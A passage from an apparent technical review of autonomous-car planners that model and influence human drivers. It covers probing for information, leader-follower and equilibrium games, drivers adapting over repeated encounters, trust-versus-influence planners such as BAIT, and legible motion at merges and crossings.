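H(b) = −Σ b(φ) · log b(φ)

Here b_t and b_t+1 are the beliefs before and after the step, φ is the driver's type, and r_goal is the ordinary reward for driving well. The weight λ sets how much ordinary driving counts relative to information. H is the entropy of the belief, a measure of uncertainty. With base-2 logarithms, entropy is 1 bit when two types are equally likely and 0 when the planner is certain.

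The same measure applies to intentions. In the merge, a 60% chance of yielding leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty. After a creep that reveals the driver's intention with 90% accuracy, an average of 0.46 bits remains, so the creep provides about half a bit of information.

With this bonus, the car began to probe other drivers by nudging into the next lane, braking lightly in front of a following driver, or inching into an intersection. An attentive driver reacts to such a movement, while a distracted driver tends to carry on. When the response suggested that the driver was distracted, the car returned to its lane, braked less, or stopped and even backed out of the intersection.

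Eight people aged 21 to 26 took part in the user study. They drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a mobile phone in others. On average, the planner gave "attentive" a probability of 0.66 when the driver was paying attention and 0.34 when the driver was playing. These averages combine runs with and without probing, so they don't show how much probing helped. Sadigh and colleagues found that probing moved the planner's belief closer to the truth for both attentive and distracted drivers (p < 0.0001). They plot this gain over time but don't give an average improvement.

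Probing can be dangerous, and the drivers the car most needs to identify are also the least likely to get out of its way. The thesis reports that the ordinary reward sometimes failed to balance safety and progress adequately, and the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or even hit it.

The bonus also rewards information that the car can't use. If the chance that the driver will yield is only 20%, creeping would still gain 0.36 bits on average. But even if the driver then appeared to yield, the chance of yielding would rise only to 69%, which is too low to commit, so the car should drop back whatever it sees. Creeping loses a point, so a POMDP planner wouldn't do it here, but a planner with a bonus of three points per bit would. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that balancing information against driving is unsolved, and they don't claim to solve the full POMDP any better than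 other methods.

The thesis also applies the method in simulation to an intention rather than to attention. The car has to find out whether a driver alongside means to merge into its lane. A car that only watches stays level with the human and remains unsure. The probing car slows down and shifts aside, and a driver who means to merge then starts to move over. The human completes the merge sooner, although the car's reward includes nothing for helping. The human's intention stays the same throughout, so the test does not cover changing it.

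### Separating learning from influence

In the creeping example, suppose the creep also raises the chance of yielding from 60% to 80%. If p is the chance of yielding after the creep, creeping and then deciding is worth

8p − 5(1 − p) = 13p − 5

This is 2.8 points at 60% and 5.4 at 80%. The table shows the best the car can do with and without each effect.

| | Creeping reveals nothing | Creeping reveals the intention with 90% accuracy |
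|---|---|---|
| Chance of yielding stays at 60% | 0 (drop back) | 2.8 |
| Creeping raises it to 80% | 0 (drop back) | 5.4 |

Learning alone is worth 2.8 points. Influence adds another 2.6, but only if the car can observe whether it worked. Otherwise, the car would have to creep forward and then commit without knowing whether the other driver will yield, which is worth −1 point even with an 80% chance that the driver yields. Influence alone would be worthwhile only if it raised that chance above 82%.

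Influence can also work against the car. If creeping annoyed drivers and lowered their chance of yielding to 40%, its value would fall to 0.2, barely better than dropping back. Sadigh and colleagues mention that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when the car probes, but their model can't represent this because it assumes that the driver's internal state stays the same.

The two effects are hard to tell apart on the road. In the example, 80 of every 100 drivers yield after a creep, but 60 of them would have yielded anyway. A planner that treats intentions as fixed would count all 80 as willing from the start, and so overestimate how many drivers will yield when it doesn't creep. To measure influence, researchers need similar encounters in which the car stays in its lane, like the control condition in Sadigh's first study. That study measured changes in what people did, but neither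 study measured how often a creep changes what a driver intends to do, so the 80% is only illustrative.

### When the car assumes it leads

The merge illustrates a weakness in the leader-follower model. Suppose the human driver loses 3 points for slowing down and 40 for a near-collision.

| | Human yields | Human goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Car commits | Car 10, human −3 | Car −40, human −40 |
| Car drops back | Car 0, human −3 | Car 0, human 0 |

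If the car commits, the human's best reply is to yield, since losing 3 points is better than losing 40. A leader-follower planner predicts this reply and commits. Its calculation does not include the human's 60% chance of yielding, although at those odds committing loses 10 points on average. Some people may fail to yield because they do not notice the car, and others because they believe that they are leading and the car will give way.

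Sadigh justifies the assumption on the grounds that the planning period is short, so a person can probably guess what the car is about to do, but adds in the thesis that the model would fail in adversarial situations. Estimating how likely each of several driver types is reduces the problem, because the planner can then allow for someone who won't react.

Equilibrium models drop the assumption that the car leads. They solve for a pair of plans where neither driver could do better by changing only their own. If neither driver chooses randomly, the merge has two equilibria: the car commits and the human yields, or the car drops back and the human goes first. The theory doesn't determine which one will happen, which is one of Sadigh's reasons for avoiding equilibrium models.

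Naidja and colleagues built a planner on an equilibrium model and ran it on a real car in 2026. For any pair of plans, the planner calculates how much the car could gain by switching plans while the human's plan stayed the same, and how much the human could gain by switching while the car's plan stayed the same. The sum of the two gains is zero at an equilibrium. The planner searches for a pair of plans with a sum close to zero, and rules out any change that would make the cars collide or leave the road. With up to 160 options per driver, this took less than 50 milliseconds on average.

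On a test track, the autonomous car and a human driver approached an intersection from opposite directions, and both turned left. In one run, the autonomous car slowed to about 2 m/s. The human had left the shared area after 5.9 seconds, and the autonomous car crossed at about 6.8 seconds. In another, the human was still far away and the autonomous car went first. These runs show that a car can solve such a game fast enough to act on the solution. But the order of crossing seems to have been fairly clear in both, so they don't show how the planner would handle a real dispute over who goes first. Naidja and colleagues did not compare their planner with a leader-follower planner.

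Level-k models, which limit how many steps ahead drivers reason about each other, need neither a fixed leader nor a search for an equilibrium. A level-0 driver ignores everyone else's plans. A level-1 driver makes the best reply to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver to level-1 drivers, and so on. The result depends on how level-0 drivers are assumed to behave. In a lane change, if a level-0 car is assumed to stay in its lane, a level-1 human drives on, so a level-2 car drops back. If the level-0 car is instead assumed to change lanes regardless, the level-1 human yields, so the level-2 car goes ahead with the lane change.

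*ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a neural network that predicts from camera images how a scene will develop. One part proposes a path for the autonomous car, and another proposes paths for up to ten other road users. At each level, the network revises every path in response to the others' paths from the level below. It learns these responses from recorded driving, so nobody has to write down a reward.

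On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, ReWAM scored 90.6 out of 100. DriveLaW, the network on which Ma and colleagues based it, scored 89.1. Deeper reasoning accounts for less than half of this gain:

| Depth of reasoning | Score |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | 90.03 |
| Level 2 | 90.48 |
| Level 3 | 90.55 |
| Level 4 | 90.64 |
| Level 5 | 90.64 |

Some of the rise after level 1 may come from extra training, because Ma and colleagues started each deeper version from the finished level-1 network and trained it further.

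ReWAM's advantage over DriveLaW was largest, at 4.59 points, in the 553 scenes with the most intense interaction. This fits the idea that reasoning about others matters most when drivers depend on one another. But the advantage didn't rise steadily with interaction, since it was 1.52 points in scenes with none and only 0.60 in those with a medium amount. The other cars in this benchmark follow their recorded paths whatever the autonomous car does, so a high score shows that ReWAM fits in well with what people did, but the benchmark can't test whether ReWAM influences anyone.

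### Who moves first in recorded traffic

In *Choose Your Game Wisely* (August 2026), Li, Nie and colleagues tested the timing that these games imply against real traffic. If drivers decide simultaneously, their speeds should start to change at about the same time. If one driver leads, that driver's speed should change first, and the order should persist.

The study found 11,879 encounters in six collections of recorded traffic in which two cars were heading for the same space and at least one clearly departed from its usual speed. It compared each car's real speed with the speed the car would have had if it had merely followed its lane, slowing for bends and stop lines. A change counted when the two speeds differed by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 0.4 seconds. An encounter was concurrent if all the changes began within 0.4 seconds of one another, and sequential if one car clearly changed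 first. In most of the remaining encounters, only one car changed speed.

These are the results for merges:

| Recordings | Merges | Concurrent | Sequential | Share of sequential merges with a stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 225 | 58.7% | 37.3% | 86.9% |
| highD | 63 | 44.4% | 47.6% | 96.7% |
| inD | 92 | 54.3% | 44.7% | 81.0% |
| rounD | 258 | 50.8% | 44.6% | 95.7% |
| Waymo | 1,996 | 52.5% | 41.1% | 80.6% |
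| nuPlan | 662 | 57.5% | 33.7% | 91.9% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of merges with the timing of a leader-follower game, which ranges from 31% to 46%. A planner that assumes this structure in every merge therefore assumes a pattern that appears in fewer than half of them. Even these shares may be too high, because Li and colleagues call an order stable if it reverses no more than once, and a single reversal may be the moment when two drivers swap roles.

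Other encounters gave a similar mixture. Where paths crossed at the roundabouts in rounD, 53% of encounters were sequential and 34% concurrent.

A driver can move first without influencing anyone. Li and colleagues also checked whether the second car responded within two seconds of the first car's change, and they report a response in 41% of the pairs they could assess. In the other 59%, the second car had begun to change speed before the first car did. The calculation leaves out pairs with no response, so the share of all pairs with a response must be lower than 41%.

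About 64% of the responses came within 0.4 seconds. That is very little time to notice another car's change of speed and act on it, so some of these drivers may have anticipated the change or reacted to whatever caused it, such as a queue ahead.

The method measures only speed, so it misses a driver who makes room by steering, and it can't detect a wave or a glance. Li and colleagues also point out that timing doesn't reveal how drivers make decisions. For example, two drivers can change speed together because one expected the other to yield. The results are strong evidence against using one game for all traffic, but weaker evidence about which game a particular pair of drivers is playing.

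A planner could therefore also treat who leads as uncertain. Li and colleagues describe an earlier planner for forced merges that infers from the cars' motion which driver leads and which follows. In the running example, the hidden state would then include both whether the human means to yield and whether the human expects the car to give way.

### Is it fair to influence people?

A planner that calculates people's reactions can also exploit them. In the merge, the human brakes so that the car can take the gap. In the slowing experiment, the car slowed the human only because the researchers had rewarded it for doing so. The other driver never agreed to any of this, and probing exposes that driver to some risk so that the autonomous car can learn something. People may also resent being probed, and Sadigh and colleagues say they did not test whether drivers accept it.

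The usual reply starts from the observation, in Sadigh and colleagues' first paper on influence, that a car's actions affect other drivers "whether the car is aware of it or not". A car that stops at the end of its lane makes the people behind it brake. If the planner leaves these effects out, they still happen, but they play no part in its choice of action. Sadigh adds in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* that planning for influence makes driving more efficient and, in many settings, safer.

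A car can't avoid influencing people, but that doesn't justify every kind of influence. Pulling into a gap because the lane is ending has a purpose that other drivers can recognise and might accept, whereas pulling in front of someone just to slow them down does not, even if both manoeuvres make the driver behind brake equally hard.

Designers can, however, make the car count what its behaviour costs others. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* adds a courtesy term to the car's objective, which measures how much the car's behaviour raises the other driver's cost. In simplified form,

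total cost = car's own cost + w · (human's cost with the car's plan − human's cost without it)

where w is the weight on courtesy. Cars with this term left more space when they merged in front of a human. The term also helped to explain how real people drove in a set of recorded traffic, which suggests that human drivers take each other's costs into account as well.

The creeping example shows how the weight on the human's points affects the car's choice. When creeping raises the chance of yielding to 80%, the car gains 5.4 points on average. With the point losses from the merge game, the human loses an average of 3.2 points, 2.4 by slowing down and 0.8 through near-collisions. If the human's points count as much as the car's, creeping still yields a net gain of 2.2 points. If they count more than about 1.7 times as much, the car should drop back.

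Without influence, the human would lose 3.4 points on average, slightly more than with it, because the car would more often misread someone who was going first. Influence can therefore help drivers on average, even though 20 in every 100 slow down when they would otherwise have gone first. The average doesn't show whether this is fair to those 20.

The result also depends on what "without it" means. Almost anything the car does leaves the human worse off than an empty road would, but even a fairly pushy merge may look considerate compared with stopping at the end of the lane and blocking traffic. The effect on the human is also estimated with a model, and a model that covers only speed and distance doesn't count being startled.

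A firm limit avoids some of these problems. MOBIL, for instance, combines a penalty, set by the politeness factor, with a cap on how hard the new follower may have to brake. A planner that influences people could likewise penalize the human's delay in its reward, but never rely on anyone braking harder than a set amount, however much the car would gain.

To set either number well, designers need to know what such encounters are like for the other driver. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) measured this in simulated merges, using encounters between two human drivers as the baseline. The researchers recorded whether the merge succeeded, how safe people felt, how hard they had to work and how they rated the other vehicle's driving, for example as aggressive or predictable. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports finding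 no earlier controlled study of how human drivers are affected when an autonomous car responds to their behaviour in kind.

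## How drivers adapt over repeated encounters with the same cars

A driver who brakes for an autonomous car at one merge learns something about how such cars are likely to behave at the next. The driver may learn to close the gap earlier if the car pulls in at the same place every morning, or to speed up if doing so always makes the car drop back.

In the merge game, the human loses 3 points by yielding, and 40 by going first when the car commits. If the car commits with probability q, the human loses an average of 40q points by going first, so going first is better when q is below 7.5%. A driver who has never met the car doesn't know q and may yield to be safe. But a car that must avoid collisions has to drop back at the last moment if the human keeps coming, and a driver who learns this has little reason to yield.

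### Influence that wears off

Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how long a car can go on influencing the same people. Their simulated car used the leader-follower planner described earlier, with the reward

r = −(human's speed) − 10 · (1 if the cars collide, otherwise 0)

The car did best by slowing the human down without a crash. It modelled the human as trying to maximise the on-screen score, which rose with speed and fell by 100 for a collision. Each participant met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

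Forty-five people took part online, watching an animation of the start of each encounter and choosing from a menu whether to yield or pass. Another ten drove in person with a steering wheel and pedals. Sagheb and colleagues measured how far along the road these ten got, since a driver who yields covers less distance. The ten first practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so that ordinary improvement in driving would not affect the results.

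Both groups yielded less in the last encounter than in the first (p < 0.001 across the three settings). The online participants came to ignore the car, while the in-person drivers learned to anticipate and avoid it. The one exception was the roundabout, where online participants didn't change significantly (p = 0.248). They had rarely yielded there to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had right of way. The in-person drivers changed most clearly at the roundabout (t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001), so the online result probably doesn't mean that people fail to adapt there.

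The study had no comparison group that encountered a different car, so some of the change may have come from drivers getting used to sharing the simulated road with any other car. Drivers also had good reason to resist, because the car's only purpose was to slow them down. A car that merges because its lane is ending might influence drivers for longer. Even so, the results are good evidence that a fixed model of a driver's response can become inaccurate within a dozen encounters.

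### Shorter gaps in front of Waymo's cars

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) looked for similar behaviour on real roads. In 25,906 scenes recorded by Waymo's autonomous cars, they found 706 cut-ins by human drivers ahead of the Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of nearby human-driven cars.

| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human-driven car |
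|---|---|---|
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Median gap when the car behind was doing 40–65 km/h | 7.51 m | 9.25 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed advantage of the car cutting in | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

Drivers may be exploiting a car that they know won't contest the gap. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may also have correctly judged that a car which brakes smoothly and reliably needs less room. The last row of the table suggests a more ordinary explanation. A gap that is opening quickly is safer than one of the same length that isn't, so a faster driver can reasonably accept less space. Waymo's cars also tend to leave longer gaps themselves, which changes the gaps available to drivers.

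The recordings don't show whether any of these drivers had encountered a Waymo car before, so they can't show whether drivers learn from repeated encounters. They are consistent with the idea that people exploit cautious cars, but gaps under 5 metres were rare, which is evidence against the more alarming versions of that idea.

Drivers adapt in different directions. In the simulated merges of *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, everyone who noticed that some vehicles behaved differently reported changing their own driving. About half sped up to get ahead and the rest held back. In a simulator study by Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, drivers' responses also differed significantly between cars that yielded, cars that didn't and cars that reacted to them.

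### Making the car harder to anticipate

If people stop yielding because they can predict the car, designers can make it less predictable. Sagheb and colleagues tried three ways of doing this in 2022:

- **Noise.** The car adds small random changes to its planned steering and acceleration, within limits meant to prevent collisions.
- **Varied trajectories.** The car's reward includes a bonus for driving differently from before. The bonus grows with the distance between the new trajectory and the most similar earlier one.
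- **Unclear aims.** The reward includes λ · H(bⁱ⁺¹), where bⁱ⁺¹ is what the human will believe at the next encounter about whether the car cares about avoiding a collision. H is entropy, as in the bonus for probing, and λ sets the size of the bonus.

Each version of the planner was run against five kinds of simulated driver for 100 encounters. The version that kept drivers unsure of the car's aims slowed all five kinds more than either the original planner or the noisy version did.

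They then tested this version on people, using a drone instead of a car. Eleven participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while the drone flew across their path. The ordinary drone backed away whenever a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable drone switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. Over 25 crossings with each, the unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away (p < 0.001).

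The experiment didn't include a drone that always gave way late, so the advantage may have come from boldness rather than unpredictability. The experiment is also weak evidence that people adapt. The ordinary drone backed away for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

### Learning how a partner's strategy changes

A designer can also have software learn how one encounter changes the next. Xie and colleagues, who gave the example of a commuter meeting the same car every day, do this with two neural networks. An encoder compresses the record of encounter i into eight numbers, zⁱ⁺¹, which represent the strategy the other party will use next time. A decoder uses those numbers to predict what will happen in encounter i + 1. Training the two networks to predict well makes z capture what matters about the other party's strategy,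 so the designer doesn't have to define "cautious" or "aggressive" beforehand.

A third network chooses the robot's actions given z, and training adjusts it to maximise

Σᵢ γⁱ · (total reward in encounter i)

where γ is the discount factor. Because the sum covers future encounters, the robot can accept a worse result today if it leads the other party to a more convenient strategy tomorrow.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on a robot that blocked shots in air hockey. Its opponent, another robot, always aimed away from where it was last blocked. The method blocked 91% of the final 100 shots, compared with 44% for a standard learning method that did not model strategy. When blocks on the left earned a bonus, the method led the opponent to shoot left 41% of the time instead of about a third.

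A human expert was harder to play against. A simpler version of the method, which predicted the opponent's strategy without trying to influence it, blocked 29 of 40 shots, while the standard method blocked 18. Xie and colleagues judged the learned behaviour too brittle for a proper study with people.

The method also assumes that everyone changes strategy by the same rule. After a car brakes for no visible reason, one commuter may avoid it the next day while another leaves it more room. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) therefore gives the encoder the last four encounters instead of one, so it can also infer which rule the current partner follows. With a new partner, the robot keeps the skills it has learned and relearns only its predictions.

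In Parekh and colleagues' user study, a robot arm slid four blocks towards a person, some closer than others, to get the person to stack them in an order that only the robot knew. Over the last five of 35 towers, the new method did significantly better than an earlier one that assumed a fixed rule (p < 0.001). But the researchers had told the 18 participants which rule to follow, such as building from the top down, so the study tested whether the robot could respond to a rule, not how people adapt on their own.

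Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, gave people more freedom by letting 22 participants choose where to hide on a circle in a virtual game of tag. The new method caught them 37% more often than the one by Xie and colleagues. Participants played 15,000 rounds against each method, or about 680 per person. A car that met the same commuter once per working day would take more than two and a half years to reach 680 encounters. A fleet could pool its experience across drivers, but it would still have to recognise each driver to look up their last four meetings.

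### Two speeds of change in one model

Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, fit these approaches into a single model. It describes the human with three equations:

a_H = π(s, z)

z′ = g_short(s, a_C, a_H, z, φ)

φ′ = g_long(s, a_C, a_H, φ)

Here s is the visible situation, and a_C and a_H are the actions of the car and the human. The human acts on a current strategy z, which changes according to rules φ, and the rules can change too. In the merge, a driver might start with the rule "be careful when that car moves over". After the car has pulled in a dozen times, the rule might become "speed up when that car moves over". The car can observe s but has to infer z and φ, so this is a mixed-observability problem like the one Bandyopadhyay and colleagues solved for fixed intentions.

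Sagheb and colleagues show that earlier methods are simplified versions of this model. The leader-follower planner sets z equal to the car's plan, which the human is assumed to know, and drops φ, so nothing about the human remains hidden. The method by Xie and colleagues keeps z hidden but holds φ fixed. It also uses the QMDP approximation, so it gives actions no extra value for revealing how a person adapts.

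Twenty college-age participants drove against the full model, the leader-follower planner and a noisy version of that planner. They met each one 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The full model held them back more than either of the others in both settings (p < 0.001). It also caused fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it caused about as many as the noisy planner. Participants learned to get around the noisy planner much as they did the one without noise, presumably because small random movements around a familiar plan don't hide the plan. They rated the full model the hardest to predict.

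The 2025 paper also presents the drone experiment as a test of a simplified version of the framework. This is the same experiment on the same 11 people, not a second confirmation. All the tests involved one human at a time, and each additional person adds another z and φ to infer.

### BAIT, a planner that also counts trust

If a planner keeps its influence by being hard to read, people may stop trusting it. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, presented by Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues in July 2026, includes both effects in a planner for repeated merges.

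Their z is the weight that the driver currently gives to making progress and to avoiding a collision. It can change within seconds. Their φ is the driver's expectation of the car, which changes slowly. At 0 the driver is sure that the car will push in, and at 1 the driver is sure that it will give way. The driver chooses action a in situation s with probability

P(a | s, z) ∝ exp(−η · z·c(s, a))

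where c lists the costs of the action, such as lost progress or a risk of collision, and η sets how consistently the driver picks low-cost actions. The expectation φ affects the driver's actions only through z. A driver who thinks that the car will give way puts more weight on progress.

The tracking software keeps 20 guesses about φ, and for each of them 50 guesses about z. It first moves the guesses forward:

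φ′ ~ 0.98 · Beta(50φ, 50(1 − φ)) + 0.02 · Beta(1, 1)

z′ = z + 0.5 · (z_target(φ′) − z) + noise

The first Beta distribution keeps φ′ close to φ, with a standard deviation of about 0.07 when φ is 0.5. The second gives φ a 2% chance of jumping anywhere between 0 and 1, so the software can recover from a bad estimate. The variable z moves halfway to its target at each step.

The software then weighs the guesses. It favours values of z that explain the driver's last five actions, with the most recent counting most. For φ it uses the same evidence and adds a clue from the car's own behaviour:

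b ← 0.75 · b + 0.25 · y

Here b estimates how much the driver expects the autonomous car to yield, and the clue y is near 0 when that car has just pushed in and near 1 when it has hung back. If b starts at 0.8 and the car pushes in for three steps, b falls to 0.60, then 0.45, then 0.34. The clue counts only when the cars are within 25 metres of each other and the autonomous car is ahead.

The planner samples 100 sequences of actions and in effect rules out any that carry too high a risk of a collision or a failed merge. Among the rest it balances two costs:

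cost = β · C_influence + (1 − β) · C_trust

C_influence = 0.8 · (1 − H(φ))² + 0.2 · φ²

C_trust = 0.9 · H(φ)² + 0.1 · (1 − φ)²

H(φ) is the driver's uncertainty, in bits, about whether the car will yield. The weight β ranges from 0 (only trust counts) to 1 (only influence counts).

| What the driver expects | φ | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car will certainly push in | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
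| It could go either way | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| The car will certainly give way | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The influence cost is lowest when the driver can't predict what the car will do, but the trust cost is lowest when the driver can. The formula therefore equates trust with predictability, an assumption about people that needs testing.

β can take any value in its range, but the version Mun and colleagues recommend only switches between the two ends. It switches to influence if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if φ rises above 0.7, and otherwise returns to trust.

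### What people thought of it

Thirty people drove in a simulator against three versions of the planner, with 20 merges against each, and rated them on a seven-point scale.

| Median rating | Trust only | Switching | Influence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the car's safety | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Comfort | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Tension or unease | 3 | 5 | 5 |

Participants yielded least to the trust-only car, and they exploited it more as the merges went on. They yielded significantly more to the switching car than to the trust-only car (p < 0.01), with no detectable difference between the switching and influence-only cars (p = 0.811). They also trusted the switching car more than the influence-only car (p = 0.0128). But its median trust rating was 3, which is below the middle of the scale, and only one point above the influence-only car's rating and two points below the trust-only car's.

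Mun and colleagues also report that the software tracked φ accurately during the study. Nobody can observe a driver's expectations directly, so the researchers compared the software's estimates with values calculated afterwards from the recordings. Both methods used the same assumptions about how φ relates to driving, so their agreement shows that the fast software matches a slower calculation, but not that participants held those expectations.

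In a trial with two small electric vehicles, the switching planner ran on board and merged ahead of a human driver in ten repeated encounters. Precise satellite positioning removed any doubt about where the cars were. The trial shows that the planner is fast enough to run on a real vehicle, but no other planner was tested for comparison, so it can't show that the driver yielded because of BAIT.

### Influence against trust

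Sunberg and Kochenderfer expected that modelling intentions would allow richer communication on the road. The planners in this section model people in more detail than the freeway planners did, but the most influential ones use that detail to give people less information. One of them works by leaving people unsure whether the car will try to avoid hitting them, so the low ratings for trust and comfort are not surprising.

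The conflict would be less severe if a car could be both predictable and assertive. Mun and colleagues simulated such a car and found that it held the driver back no better than the trust-only car did. They concluded that a car's influence depends on how predictable it is, not on what the driver expects it to do. But this result largely follows from how they programmed the simulated driver, which turned aggressive after being fairly sure of the car for six steps, whatever it expected the car to do. In the merge game, a driver who is certain that the car will commit should yield. The user study did not include this version, so the question is still open for real people.

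A car can't announce that it will always go, because it must still stop for someone who refuses to yield. It could be predictable about when it takes its turn, for example by going whenever it has right of way and yielding otherwise. The online participants who rarely yielded at the roundabout may have been following a rule like this. A shared rule would give people a reason other than fear of a crash to let the car go, though some drivers would no doubt still test it.

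The value of making a car unpredictable also depends on how much harm drivers do by exploiting a predictable one. A car that loses a gap usually has to wait for another, which annoys its passengers and the traffic behind, but a driver who misjudges a deliberately unpredictable car may hit it. On the present evidence, the harm from exploitation looks too small to justify hiding a car's intentions on public roads.

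### An hour in a simulator and years on the road

*A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy* (2020) called it unclear how human driving would evolve around autonomous cars. Too few of these cars were on the road to test the competing theories, so the survey recommended simulators, but warned that people may behave unrealistically in them. The Waymo recordings have since provided data from real traffic, but each scene lasts only 9.1 seconds and none follows the same driver from month to month.

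The laboratory studies show that people can adapt quickly, but not where the adaptation ends. In 2022, Sagheb and colleagues tested for a change between the first and last encounters, which doesn't establish whether yielding had levelled off or was still falling. Participants also met the same car repeatedly in one sitting, played for points and could not get hurt. Fear of a real crash might make drivers slower to test a car's limits.

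Real encounters may be days apart, which gives drivers time to forget what they learned. But cars in a fleet may all run the same software, so what a driver learns from one applies to the rest, and drivers can tell each other about it. A software update can make that knowledge wrong overnight. To measure the combined effect, researchers would have to follow the same drivers for months in a city with many autonomous cars, and record how often each driver yields and how large a gap each one accepts.

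## Signals between autonomous cars and people

People usually get past one another more easily when each can tell what the other intends to do, although keeping drivers uncertain can make them hold back for a while. An autonomous car can help by moving in ways that show its intentions, and it also has to understand the signals that people send.

### Changing what people do and what they believe

In the merge, the autonomous car can directly change what the human driver does by pulling into the space ahead of them. The human brakes whether or not they understand why the car moved. The car can instead slow down early to let the human go first, but this acts mostly through what the human believes, because it works only if they take the slowing to mean "after you".

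The two effects differ when the human already knows the car's plan. The human would still have to brake for a car in the gap, but it would be largely pointless for the car to slow early, because the human would have gone ahead anyway. The leader-follower planners described earlier assume that the human knows the plan, so they assign no value to informing the human.

Many movements both gather information about a driver and convey information to them. For example, a car that inches forward to see how a driver responds also shows that driver that it is trying to enter the gap. Any information conveyed by a vehicle's motion is an implicit signal. An explicit signal requires a dedicated means, such as an indicator, lamp, display, horn or gesture.

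### Motion that gives away the goal

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, define a movement as legible if someone watching can quickly work out its goal, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. If a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand bottle of two, the predictable path is nearly straight, but the legible path first swings out to the right to show that the arm isn't going for the left-hand bottle.

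They score the legibility of a path ξ as

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G | ξ up to time t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Here G is the robot's real goal, and P is the probability that an observer assigns to G after watching the path up to time t. The weight f(t) = T − t falls to zero at time T, when the path ends, so the probabilities early in the path count most. The most legible path has the highest score and lets an observer infer the goal soonest. The observer is assumed to expect efficient movement, so a movement is good evidence for one goal if it would be an inefficient way to reach the others.

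The same score can compare two ways of yielding in the merge. Suppose the human starts with even odds on whether the car will yield, and each step of clear braking is three times as likely from a car that is yielding as from one that is not. The table shows the probability the human assigns to the car yielding.

| Step | Weight | Car brakes from the start | Car brakes from the third step |
|---|---|---|---|
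| 1 | 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 96% | 75% |
| 4 | 1 | 99% | 90% |
| Legibility score | | 0.86 | 0.59 |

Braking early delays the car, so a planner needs a limit on how much efficiency it may give up to make the car's intentions clear. The score also covers only one observer and one fixed goal. A driver behind the autonomous car may think early braking means there is trouble ahead. If the car changes its plan halfway through, a clear signal will have misled the human more than a vague one would have.

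### Who crosses first

In *A POMDP Treatment of Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction*, Hsu, Gopalswamy and colleagues built a planner that appears to signal, although its reward has no term for signaling. A car and a pedestrian approach a crossing without traffic lights, and it is unclear who will go first. The pedestrian has a hidden trait (cautious or reckless) and a hidden intention (to cross before or after the car). The intention can change at every step, with probabilities that depend on the trait and on how much time the pedestrian has before the car arrives.

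| Time gap | Pedestrian | Chance of meaning to go first at the next step, if the pedestrian means to go first now | Same chance, if the pedestrian means to go second now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cautious | 14% | 10% |
| Small | Reckless | 30% | 26% |
| Large | Cautious | 74% | 70% |
| Large | Reckless | 90% | 86% |

A large gap adds 60 percentage points to a simulated pedestrian's chance of going first and recklessness adds 16, but already intending to go first adds only 4. The simulated pedestrians therefore hardly commit to their decisions. One who has just decided to go first through a small gap has at least a 70% chance of abandoning that decision at the next step. Real people presumably stick to their decisions for longer. Hsu and colleagues note that psychological experiments could supply more precise values.

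The car is rewarded for speed and penalized heavily if it is on the crossing at the same time as the pedestrian. It gets no reward for learning about the pedestrian or for being understood. But its speed affects the gap, which affects the pedestrian's intention, so the planner can search for a speed that settles who goes first.

Hsu and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that human drivers in this situation first slow down, then decide what to do based on how the pedestrian responds. By contrast, the simulated car often kept up a fairly high speed, which Hsu and colleagues interpret as signaling an intention to go first. In one run, a cautious pedestrian slowed down and let the car pass. In another, a reckless pedestrian sped up, and the car adapted. The planner's belief about the pedestrian's intention followed the changes in that intention, and its belief about the pedestrian's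 trait converged on the correct one.

This is communication only in a loose sense, because the simulated pedestrian has no belief about the car's plan and reacts only to the time gap. A car that slows to let the pedestrian cross has the same effect as one that slows for a pothole, provided both would arrive at the same moment. The planner changes the pedestrian's intention by changing this gap, without conveying its plan. The simulated pedestrian also follows the same rules as the planner's model, which makes the planner's task easier than it would be with real people.

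Hsu and colleagues also ran 46 trials with a real car on a test ground. The pedestrian was a manikin on a remote-controlled base, and its operators meant it to cross either before or after the car. The car slowed to 3 m/s, and the planner took over 14 metres from the crossing, a little under five seconds away. The researchers describe two encounters, one with a hurrying pedestrian and one with a hesitant one. Both ended as intended, but the researchers give no success rate for the 46 trials.

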